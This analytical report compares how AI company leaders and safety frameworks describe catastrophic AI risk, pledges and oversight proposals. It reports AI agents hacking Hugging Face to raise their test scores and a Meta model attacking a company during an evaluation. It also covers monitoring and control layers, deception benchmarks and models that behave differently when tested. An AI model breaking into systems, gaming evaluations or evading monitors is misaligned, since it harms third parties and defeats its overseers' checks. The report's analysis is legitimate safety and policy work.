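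The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still technically keep the original promise by spending heavily at the end, which is a weakness in the promise's wording. Without a yearly minimum or published figures, outsiders could not have shown a breach. They learned of the shortfall only because employees talked to a reporter.

### Did the messaging hide the concern?

On the day Kahn's report appeared, Ozzie Gooen posted *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging?* (Gooen, 2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, accusing the company of making incompatible claims. OpenAI, he wrote, told potential recruits it would probably build transformative AI, assured the public that it was making nothing dangerous, and let investors believe that safety would cost them nothing. He advised readers to ignore the company's statements and look at its actions, which he thought resembled those of any fast-growing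 start-up.

One reader objected that he had cited nothing, and asked where OpenAI had ever claimed its work wasn't dangerous. Others cited evidence that OpenAI had acknowledged the danger, including Altman's 2015 blog post, his February 2023 promise to treat the risks as existential, his signature on the extinction statement, and the Preparedness Framework, which mentions millions of deaths.

Gooen conceded that he couldn't remember OpenAI explicitly denying the danger and said he had inferred the denial from how its leaders spoke. He restated their message as a claim that the work could be dangerous if handled badly, but that OpenAI was handling it well. He also thought the counter-examples were too general to be strong evidence. The extinction statement sounded to him like "Someone should deal with this, but not exactly us."

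Another commenter thought the real omission was that OpenAI had never said it was trying to build something with a substantial chance of ending humanity. OpenAI had not used those words, but Leike and Sutskever had come fairly close. The company was working toward AGI, and they wrote on its website that superintelligence might cause extinction and that nobody yet knew how to control it. They did not give a probability.

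A speaker whose statements seem inconsistent may hold a complicated view and choose which part to tell each audience, or may hold no consistent view and say whatever helps at the time. Altman's three descriptions of the danger in May 2023 fit the first, milder explanation, because significant harm, existential risk and extinction are compatible. OpenAI's handling of its 20% computing pledge is harder to excuse this way, because the company changed its account of what it had promised after it failed to give the Superalignment team the computing power.

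Gooen also suggested several questions for journalists. In one that still matters, he wanted Altman to explain what OpenAI would do if international coordination failed, since the company's leaders think safe AGI will need it.

Members of Congress made a related complaint that August. Warren and Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman of a "discrepancy" between his public comments and reports of what OpenAI did, and quoted back to him the words "should be a global priority" from the extinction statement he had signed.

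### "The Gentle Singularity" and after

Gooen's charge fits Altman's June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, better than it fits the documents that other readers had cited against it. Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. AI was already helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". In February 2023 he had written that a slow takeoff would be safer and that developers might have to slow down together at critical moments. In the 2025 essay, he expected the change to feel "impressive but manageable" and didn't mention slowing down.

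Nearly all of the essay is about benefits, and the word "risk" does not appear in it. Altman acknowledged that whole classes of jobs would disappear, and near the end he wrote that people must solve the safety issues. His example of misalignment was social media feeds, which keep people scrolling at the expense of what they want in the long run. In 2015, on the same blog, his example had been people washing bacteria off their hands. The feeds are a better example in one respect, because they are AI systems that already exist. But a newcomer reading the essay would think misalignment was a nuisance, and would not learn that Altman had once thought it might kill everyone.

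Altman's plan was stricter than his tone. He said developers should first solve alignment well enough to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Taken literally, this would rule out making superintelligence widely available until someone could give that guarantee. Altman didn't say who would judge whether the guarantee was good enough, or whether companies should keep making their systems more capable in the meantime.

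Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summed up the essay's apparent thesis as "AI is all upside". That summary is unfair to the passages on jobs and safety, but it is close to the impression the essay leaves. A more sympathetic newsletter, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, treated the essay as a serious attempt to inform people and to persuade them that the change would be manageable.

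Five months later, OpenAI sounded more worried. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and said nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them. It also raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. It didn't propose a slowdown, but said safety research could help the world decide whether to have one.

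OpenAI had become more cautious about regulation than it was in 2023. It described two views of AI. In the first, AI is a normal technology, as OpenAI thought existing systems roughly were, and most developers and almost all uses of it need few new rules, certainly not a different set in each of the fifty states. In the second, superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt, so ordinary regulation probably won't achieve much, and companies will have to work closely with the executive branches of several governments. OpenAI wrote that accountability to public institutions mattered most, but it no longer asked for the licensing requirements that Altman had asked Congress for.

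Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) called the post one of the company's "starkest warnings yet". The post was much milder than the July 2023 announcement, and seems stark mainly in comparison with "The Gentle Singularity".

In June 2026 OpenAI published "Built to benefit everyone: our plan", also titled "Built for broad benefit" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Altman and Pachocki began with electricity reaching an American town in the 1920s and described benefits for several paragraphs before discussing danger. The harm they discussed most was the concentration of power in a few companies, governments or people. They also wrote that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and "dangerous", and they repeated the call for an international organisation to reduce catastrophic risk, if necessary by slowing frontier development. They were unusually frank for a company about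 why they wanted outside help, conceding that commercial and national competition creates incentives that "are hard to escape".

Altman and Pachocki listed three goals for OpenAI, beginning with an automated AI researcher. They thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research, alongside its staff, by March 2028. Leike and Sutskever had also wanted an automated researcher, but theirs was meant to help alignment research catch up with AI capabilities. The new one would speed up research in general, including research on capabilities. Altman and Pachocki argued that alignment needed this help too, and predicted that AI doing AI research would soon determine the pace of progress.

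### Softer, then partly harder

| Document | Main readers | Worst harm named | Place of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Governance of superintelligence", May 2023 | Policymakers and the public | Existential risk | Ahead of the main case for benefits |
| Superalignment announcement, July 2023 | Machine-learning researchers | Human extinction | After one sentence on benefits |
| Mądry's statement, December 2023 | Senators | Catastrophic risk | Throughout |
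| "The Gentle Singularity", June 2025 | The public | Things going "really wrong" | Mostly near the end |
| "AI progress and recommendations", November 2025 | Policymakers and the public | Potentially catastrophic risk | About halfway, after benefits |
| "Built to benefit everyone", June 2026 | The public | Catastrophic risk | About halfway, after benefits |

The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in any of the last four documents. This is partly because the audiences differed. OpenAI used its strongest language when recruiting people to work on the danger, and Altman was gentlest when addressing a public that was already nervous. In June 2026, five days before "Built to benefit everyone", OpenAI (2026) listed five principles for policymakers, with the one about new risks fourth, after three about spreading power and prosperity.

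Differences in audience can't explain all of the change in tone, because it also softened between documents of the same kind. The posts of May 2023 and November 2025 were both company statements on superintelligence and public policy, but the later one has "catastrophic" in place of "existential", and shared standards among laboratories in place of an authority with powers of inspection. The tone of Altman's blog softened too, perhaps because he had far more readers in 2025 than in 2015 and far more to lose by frightening them.

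Some of the change in tone may also reflect a change in who was writing, rather than in anyone's opinion. Sutskever helped write both warnings from the summer of 2023, and he and Leike had left OpenAI by the middle of 2024. This explanation is incomplete too, since Altman put his name to the first warning.

OpenAI later took a harder line, mostly in the remedies it proposed. In November 2025 it treated a slowdown as a question for research. By June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wanted an organisation able to bring one about. This was roughly a return to the company's position of May 2023, when it had suggested a cap on the growth of capability, though it still described the danger in milder terms than it had then.

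OpenAI's leaders also did not all sound equally worried. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, Altman said that for "the first time in like more than a decade" he was thinking about what would come after superintelligence. Two months later, OpenAI published an essay in which Pachocki called for "extreme caution".

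## Google DeepMind: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and the 2025 safety paper

The founders of DeepMind were discussing human-level AI and its dangers years before Altman blogged about either. Shane Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and a year later they started the company with Mustafa Suleyman. According to McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled at Stanford that he had told investors step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI and Anthropic have explained their positions mainly in essays, but Google DeepMind's main written statement of its position is a technical paper of more than 100 pages, which 30 researchers, including Legg but not Hassabis, published in April 2025.

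On 5 August 2026 Hassabis announced that he was moving from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind and becoming chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Hassabis said he wanted time for the big picture, while Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, noted that the change came amid delayed models and a string of departures. He has made his statements since then with less direct control over what the laboratory builds.

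### Legg's estimates

Legg has been more willing than Hassabis to give numbers. In a 2011 interview he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no war or other disaster interrupted research. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said the chance within about a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that he doubted anybody had a good estimate. Because the question assumed the AI was badly made, his answer wasn't an overall p(doom). But he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

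In the same interview he called safety research a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody could make a system safe without knowing roughly how it would work. He also thought too few people were aware of the risk, but worried that companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

By 2023 Legg was fairly optimistic, telling TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would work out by 2028 how to make powerful AI behave as its creators intend. He still put the chance of human-level AI by that year at 50%. If the two estimates were independent, there would be a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) of having human-level AI but no solution by 2028. That figure is only illustrative, because rapid progress in AI would leave less time for safety work, and an unsolved problem would not necessarily lead to extinction. Legg's forecast has hardly changed since. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival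 of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 and expected full AGI within a decade.

Legg has also made a point of discussing the danger with people who apply to work for him. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future.

### Hassabis and the missing number

Hassabis warned about recklessness before ChatGPT came out. In November 2022 he said he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" and compared some people in his field to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material (recalled in Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). Six months later he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

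He has been less specific since. In June 2025 he told Wired (2025) that if developers built the first AI systems unsafely or with the wrong values, "that could be also very bad". According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, he called p(doom) "non-zero" in an interview later that year but would not quantify it. "Non-zero" could mean one in a million or nine in ten, though it rules out LeCun's view that the risk is effectively zero. Declining to invent a figure is defensible, given that Legg thought nobody had a good one.

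Hassabis is more willing to predict when AGI will arrive, and his timelines have shortened quickly. In the interview where he refused to quantify p(doom), he expected AGI in five to ten years. Early in 2026 he thought it was three to five years away, and by October he thought it was two to three, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

His proposed remedy has changed too. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he argued that competition makes AI harder to keep safe and that rules work only if most nations agree to them. He doubted that they would, citing climate change, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). In July 2026, he proposed starting with one country, asking the United States in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded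 organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight.

Frontier developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. The tests would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* described this as potentially "a mandated pause", which is stronger than what Hassabis wrote. He did not say what evidence would justify a slowdown, who would decide on it, or whether a company could refuse.

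Hassabis wanted the watchdog to be running by the end of the year. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he warned that within 18 months open-source models might have advanced hacking abilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats, and that no government could recall them. That September he backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning*, he told an audience in Dublin in October that recent hacks by AI agents were "early warning shots". He said incidents could become major within the next couple of years unless companies and governments did more to secure their systems.

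### Severe harm and four kinds of risk

The researchers' 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is more explicit about the worst case. Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out to prevent "severe harm", meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They deliberately set no exact threshold. A fatal crash by a self-driving car falls below it, because human drivers regularly cause such crashes, and existential risks that permanently destroy humanity are clearly above it. They thought society, not Google DeepMind, should judge the cases in between.

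"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" favours a strategy much like OpenAI's iterative deployment for most risks. It calls for precaution against severe harm, because waiting to see such harm happen would be unacceptable. Its example is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had to use calculations to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. But precautions chosen before there is much evidence may turn out to be useless or even harmful.

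They sort risks by the kind of remedy each needs:

- **Misuse.** A user deliberately gets the AI to do harm, for instance by having it help attack critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment.** The AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. It might give confident answers that survive human checking although it "knows" they are wrong.
- **Mistakes.** The AI does harm without realising it. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance.
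- **Structural risks.** Harm arises from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

This scheme divides loss of control among three categories. Losing control of an AI counts as misuse if someone deliberately sets it loose, misalignment if it escapes by itself, and a structural risk if people gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

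Shah and colleagues deal only with misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and gradual release, to make severe harm from them much less likely. They leave out structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone. That is a reasonable limit for a technical paper, but it excludes the commercial and geopolitical race, which Hassabis described in his 2026 essay as the reason the field lacks the time to get safety right. Shah and colleagues say that governance is "equally if not more important" than their subject. One developer's safeguards don't stop a criminal from using a model from another developer that has none.

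### The assumptions

The plan depends on five assumptions. The first two are that AI will continue to develop from today's methods and that it will not stop improving at human level. The third is that very capable AI, meaning AI that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, could plausibly exist by 2030. The fourth is that progress could accelerate once AI does AI research, and the fifth is that capability will grow without large, sudden jumps.

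Shah and colleagues explain the fourth assumption with a model from growth economics. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *c*. Research effort is then *cA*, and efficiency improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* *c*^*λ* *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

where *θ* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Doubling *A* doubles the research effort, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^*λ*, but the harder ideas divide it by 2^*β*. If *λ*/*β* is above 1, each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before, and growth runs away. If it is below 1, growth slows.

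The best data come from computer chess, where economists have estimated the ratio at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A ratio below 1 points to a slowdown, but the margin of error easily includes 1. In several other fields the median estimate is above 1, though not by a statistically significant amount. The model overestimates growth because it leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and underestimates it because it leaves out new chips. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible enough to plan for.

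The fifth assumption is compatible with this because it measures progress against inputs rather than time. Shah and colleagues expect no big jump in general ability for a given increase in computing power, data and research effort. If AI systems doing research multiply that effort, progress could be smooth by this measure and still be fast enough to surprise people. Shah and colleagues therefore want AI to speed up safety work as well.

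Continuity is also where they differ most from Soares, who told Altman in 2023 that he expected AI to change sharply whatever the release schedule. Their evidence for continuity is fairly good for general ability. One study they cite predicted scores on broad sets of tests to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power, though that is a wide margin if the test measures something dangerous. Single skills are less predictable. They found a few cases in which a model went from chance to over 90% accuracy in one step, including GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems, but these steps took roughly ten times the computing power or more. They also acknowledge that, after a company has finished its safety tests, somebody outside it might discover a technique that suddenly makes its released models much more capable.

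### Two lines of defence

To guard against misuse, a developer first tests whether a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, limits access to vetted users and protects the model from theft. A separate team then tries to break these safeguards. Google DeepMind applies this approach through its Frontier Safety Framework.

The first line of defence against misalignment is to train a model that has the intended goals. Shah and colleagues propose "amplified oversight", their name for scalable oversight, to judge the work of systems more capable than people. This might involve a debate between two copies of a model. Developers would also search for unusual situations in which the model behaves badly, and train it on those.

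The second line is meant to work even if the first has failed. The developer treats the model as a company would treat an employee who may be a spy, giving it only the access its task requires and recording what it does. A monitoring system that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one. Hassabis asked for part of this in Dublin, when he urged companies and governments to build secure environments for testing AI agents, according to Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*.

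Shah and colleagues leave superintelligence for later work, along with the danger that a model's goals change as it learns during use. They hope that each aligned system will help align its more capable successor. Only the first line of defence, aligning the model itself, allows this. A closely guarded misaligned system may be unable to do severe harm, but nobody could trust it with research that people can't easily check. Leike, then at OpenAI, had made automated alignment research the centre of his plan, whereas Shah and colleagues see it as a way to speed up the rest of theirs.

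### What outsiders can check

The technical paper and Hassabis's essay answer the five questions from the start of this report differently:

| Question | Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | Hassabis, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Severe harm, including existential risk | Cyber, nuclear and biological threats; losing control of self-improving systems |
| How likely, how soon? | No probability; very capable AI plausible by 2030 | No probability; AGI in "a few short years" |
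| Why build? | Higher living standards, faster science, wider access to knowledge | Medicines, clean energy, abundance |
| What would slow it? | Dangerous abilities trigger safeguards | A standards body could coordinate a slowdown |
| Who checks? | The company, perhaps with outside partners | The standards body |

A long technical paper gives critics more to test than an essay does. Anyone can check public benchmark scores for the jumps that Shah and colleagues think unlikely. They also wrote that developers could still argue in 2025 that their models were too weak to do severe harm, but that this argument "may stop applying soon". Outsiders can now ask Google which argument has replaced it. Altman's 2023 promise to change plans if the balance of risks shifted gives critics nothing as specific to check.

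But the paper commits the company to very little. Shah and colleagues call it a research agenda, and their tests determine when to add safeguards but not when to stop building. They also want "significant evidence" before anyone gives up the benefits of AGI, which fits poorly with their case for acting against severe harm before the evidence is available. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic had put the burden of proof on the developer.

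Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how little a research agenda guarantees. In late March 2025, about a week before the paper appeared, the company released an experimental version of the model without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests. Google published a short card about three weeks later, but critics said it had too little detail to judge the model's risks. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking transparency commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring those commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, went through rigorous safety checks. It had said in the spring that the release was experimental and that documentation would come with the full launch. Calling the release experimental is a poor excuse, because the public could already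 use the model, but the delay doesn't show that Google skipped the tests. In his 2026 essay, Hassabis listed publishing model cards with technical details among the practices frontier laboratories should adopt.

### What Hassabis leaves unsaid

Hassabis's essay does not mention extinction, although he had signed the 2023 statement about it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, complained that Hassabis wouldn't name the dangers he had in mind, and that a newcomer could easily think he meant job losses. Soares objected that Hassabis wrote "even the experts disagree" without explaining that, in Soares's view, they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%.

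Soares also complained that Hassabis had no plan for dealing with a model that proved dangerous. That is slightly unfair, since a model that failed compulsory tests could not be sold in the United States. Eli Tyre raised a better objection when he asked whether a company could escape the scheme by using a model only internally, to build stronger ones. The Hugging Face attack that July had exposed the same gap in OpenAI's release policy. Mowshowitz thought the standards body would be a real improvement, but far too small a response to the danger that Hassabis's own words implied.

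Alex Turner, a core contributor to the paper, resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 after failing to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. In October he put the chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years at one in three, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). His view is far darker than the one in the paper, but it is little evidence of what Hassabis or Legg believes.

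The evidence that the founders say less than they believe is therefore mixed. Legg has talked about extinction on the record since 2011, and the company used the words "existential risks" in a paper with his name on it. The charge fits Hassabis's essay better, since he wrote it to win support for a policy and had spent months briefing the Trump administration and others on the plan. He explained his general approach in the October profile, saying that he was "very much in the solutions business" and thought it irresponsible to raise problems without trying to solve them. But readers can't judge whether a standards body is an adequate solution until they know whether the problem includes human extinction.

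## Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Chinese developers

Nobody in Meta's leadership signed the May 2023 statement on extinction, and the company's chief AI scientist was one of the best-known critics of such warnings.

### LeCun's case against the warnings

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. By 2023 the other two were warning about superintelligence, while LeCun was calling fears of existential risk "preposterous". He explained why in a TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*.

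He argued that intelligence is separate from the desire to dominate, and that people want power because they evolved as a social, hierarchical species. He gave orangutans as an example of animals that are clever but not social and have no wish to dominate. In a Twitter exchange that year, partly reproduced in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, he wrote that AI systems would take over only if someone "specifically designed" them to.

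He also thought nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system, and that making language models bigger would not produce one. He called language models an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines. He thought that once a good design existed, engineers would make it safe through decades of refinement, as they had with jet engines. They would hard-wire objectives into the system so that it could not produce any output that broke its guardrails. He compared writing those guardrails to writing laws for people.

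These points are stronger together. In most arguments for catastrophe, a system gets its aims from a training process that nobody fully understands, and then becomes much more intelligent. LeCun expected a different kind of system, whose developers would know its objectives because they had written them. Its early versions would be weak, and engineers could correct them while mistakes still did little harm. Anyone predicting extinction would have to explain why engineers would build the dangerous design instead, and why they would continue after watching weaker versions misbehave.

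The main reply is that even an AI with no desire to dominate would have reason to stay switched on and gain resources, because both usually help it achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Orangutans differ because they have no goals that more computers would help them achieve.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 supports this reply. OpenAI's agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the hacking test they were taking, and broke in to improve their scores, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. Nobody had designed them to attack a company. LeCun could fairly answer that these agents ran on language models, which lack the hard-wired guardrails he proposes. But the leading developers have not followed his recommendation for how to build AI, so it gives no reason to expect that the AI they do build will be safe.

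His comparisons to laws and jets also have problems. Clever people with good lawyers routinely obey the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and a superintelligence might find loopholes that its developers could not imagine. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind modern aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. After each crash, other people could investigate, but nobody could do so after human extinction. Refinement also takes time, and Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that companies and countries are racing toward greater capability without the methods or institutions to prevent loss of control.

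A commenter on the Twitter exchange thought the real disagreement was about how much warning people would get and whether companies like Meta would reliably stop if they couldn't make AI safe. LeCun was confident that they would. He admitted to TIME that working at Meta influenced his opinion "to some extent". Fortune (2026) reported that he was similarly sceptical of predictions of mass unemployment.

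### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg has argued mostly about who will have superintelligence. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter dated 30 July 2025, he wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun improving themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He wanted everyone to have their own superintelligence. He wrote two sentences about the danger, saying that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

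Those last words were news because Meta was known in AI for giving away its Llama models. Anyone could download their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and a company cannot recall weights once it has released them. In 2023 LeCun defended the practice, saying that the feared wave of disinformation, cyberattacks and engineered pathogens had not appeared. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, thought the letter might signal a retreat from open releases, and Meta did release its next major model, Muse Spark, without the weights. Safety may not have been the main reason, as *Life After Llama* described Meta positioning itself to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

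The retreat was partial. On 10 August 2026 Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a model with downloadable weights, and said it intended to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. The same day Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he wrote that he was surprised so many people developing AI were "filled with doom". He also wrote that he could not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it.

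Even so, the essay has a section on existential risk, in which Zuckerberg accepts that AI could gain enough power to put humanity "in peril", though he gives no probability. He proposes a balance of power in which billions of people have agents pursuing different goals and several companies have models with different values, so that they all check one another. He writes that one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but that the courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to keep their strongest models to themselves.

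Lawyers are a favourable example because a court makes each side wait for the other and then decides between them. Biological weapons are a harder case because an attacker has to succeed only once, while defenders have to develop a vaccine and get it to millions of people. Zuckerberg treats biology differently, asking for controls on dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. But he would adjust his strategy only once harmful examples began to emerge, and Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought it unacceptable to wait until severe harm was observed. Agents built on the same few models might also share faults, which would make them poor checks on one another.

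Zuckerberg also argues that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, developers must have aligned them with individuals' interests. But users can judge an agent only by its behaviour, so a deceptive agent could also win their trust.

He is more open about recursive self-improvement. He thinks that any lab that doesn't devote substantial computing power to it will fall behind, and that a self-improving system could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. He wants Meta and like-minded companies to spend enough on self-improvement to keep up, while using most of their computing power to serve people.

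His own figure shows why a majority of computing power may not be enough. If a self-improving system has 10% of the world's computing power and becomes 100 times as efficient, it has the equivalent of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, compared with 0.9 for everyone else, an advantage of about eleven to one. The plan works only if everyone else gets the improvements quickly. Zuckerberg writes that rivals copy innovations within months, but he also calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable".

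Zuckerberg wrote that laboratories should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if a self-improving system showed any sign of harmful behaviour, but he gave no clearer condition for stopping. For outside checks, he proposed giving the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could secure critical systems. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. Zuckerberg controls the company, so he could presumably replace directors who opposed him, but he has at least said that he should not decide alone.

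Zuckerberg's essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which attacked the company during a test by the outside evaluator Irregular.

When other executives called for a slower pace that September, Zuckerberg replied that each lab already had the responsibility and incentive to go as slowly as safety required. He argued that users would reject misaligned agents and that companies would be liable for harm. He said Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security without asking its rivals to do the same (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

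The delay is evidence that a company can slow down alone. But customers only punish the faults they notice, and the harm may fall on someone else, such as a company that a model attacks during a test. Liability can deter some of that harm, up to the amount the developer can pay. It can't deter an existential catastrophe, because no courts would be left to award damages.

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in 2026, includes a new section on loss of control over AI, with a scenario in which a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. However, Meta had promised in its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* that it "will stop development" of a model that reached the critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. The new instruction for such models is "Develop with Mitigations", and development may continue only if catastrophic risks are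 "within acceptable levels".

This may be a small change in practice, and the new policy is stricter in one respect. A model used to reach the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but now it does so if continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. However, Meta has dropped its clearest statement on whether it would stop development, the question that divided LeCun from his critics.

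### Musk's truth-seeking machine

Musk signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. By 18 April he had announced a ChatGPT alternative called "TruthGPT", and in July he launched xAI. According to Tesmanian, he said he would pause AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he would try to "grow an AI in a good way".

Musk did not break the letter's terms, since xAI had nothing more powerful than GPT-4. But a pause for the leaders would have helped a newcomer like xAI catch up. That is a reason to be suspicious of his motives for signing, though not of his concern about AI, which was much older than xAI.

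In November 2023, after attending Britain's AI Safety Summit, Musk said that "the probability of [AI] going bad is not 0%" (Taylor, 2023, *Elon Musk's AI startup is about to release its tech*). Like Hassabis's "non-zero", this is consistent with almost any probability. The following March, Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton, who puts the risk of extinction at 10–20%. Musk did not say what period his estimate covered.

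Musk thought xAI would improve the odds because a "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking" AI would favour humanity. He reasoned that a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. The Decoder (2023) reported that he compared this to people respecting chimpanzees and not wanting to exterminate them.

Dazed (2023) objected that people are intensely curious about nature but have still wiped out entire species. Even if the chimpanzee comparison holds, it is not very comforting, because people have caged chimpanzees and experimented on them. A curious AI might be satisfied with a small human population, or with good records of one. To rely on an AI's curiosity, xAI would first need a way to give it a motive that lasts as it grows more capable, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

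A better argument for truth-seeking is that an AI that reliably told the truth would be far easier to supervise, because much of the difficulty of controlling an advanced AI comes from the possibility that it will deceive the people testing it. Musk did not emphasise this argument.

By that standard, xAI's record is poor. Its *Risk Management Framework*, published in August 2025, named malicious use and loss of control as the two major categories of risk. For loss of control, it treated a model as acceptable for release if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The ailabwatch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called this "crazy". A week later xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%.

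xAI argued that the model still posed a low risk because it had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and few people would use it as a general assistant. The critic asked what analysis of loss of control could leave out coding agents. That was a good question, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later did so by writing and running code.

xAI promises in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, to continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company tests for deception and flattery, but the framework's passages on loss of control contain no numerical limit. The framework calls exact scenarios "speculative", which is true in that nobody can specify them precisely, and refers to "speculation" that a superintelligence might "hypothetically" escape and wreak havoc. Musk, however, had told audiences that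 AI might well end humanity, and that September he endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

### Suppliers and investors

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips most frontier developers use to train their models. In March 2026 he distinguished between warning people and scaring them with "a science fiction version of AI", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says we don’t need to fear AI* (2026).

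Huang expanded on this distinction at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September. Kenh14's *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế* reported that he separated engineering faults, which people can investigate and fix, from scenarios in which civilisation is destroyed. He thought the probabilities given for those scenarios had no scientific basis. He recommended addressing the faults with isolated test environments and independent checks similar to financial audits. He thought recursive self-improvement was a collection of familiar techniques that developers could keep separate from their products, which would go through strict controls before release.

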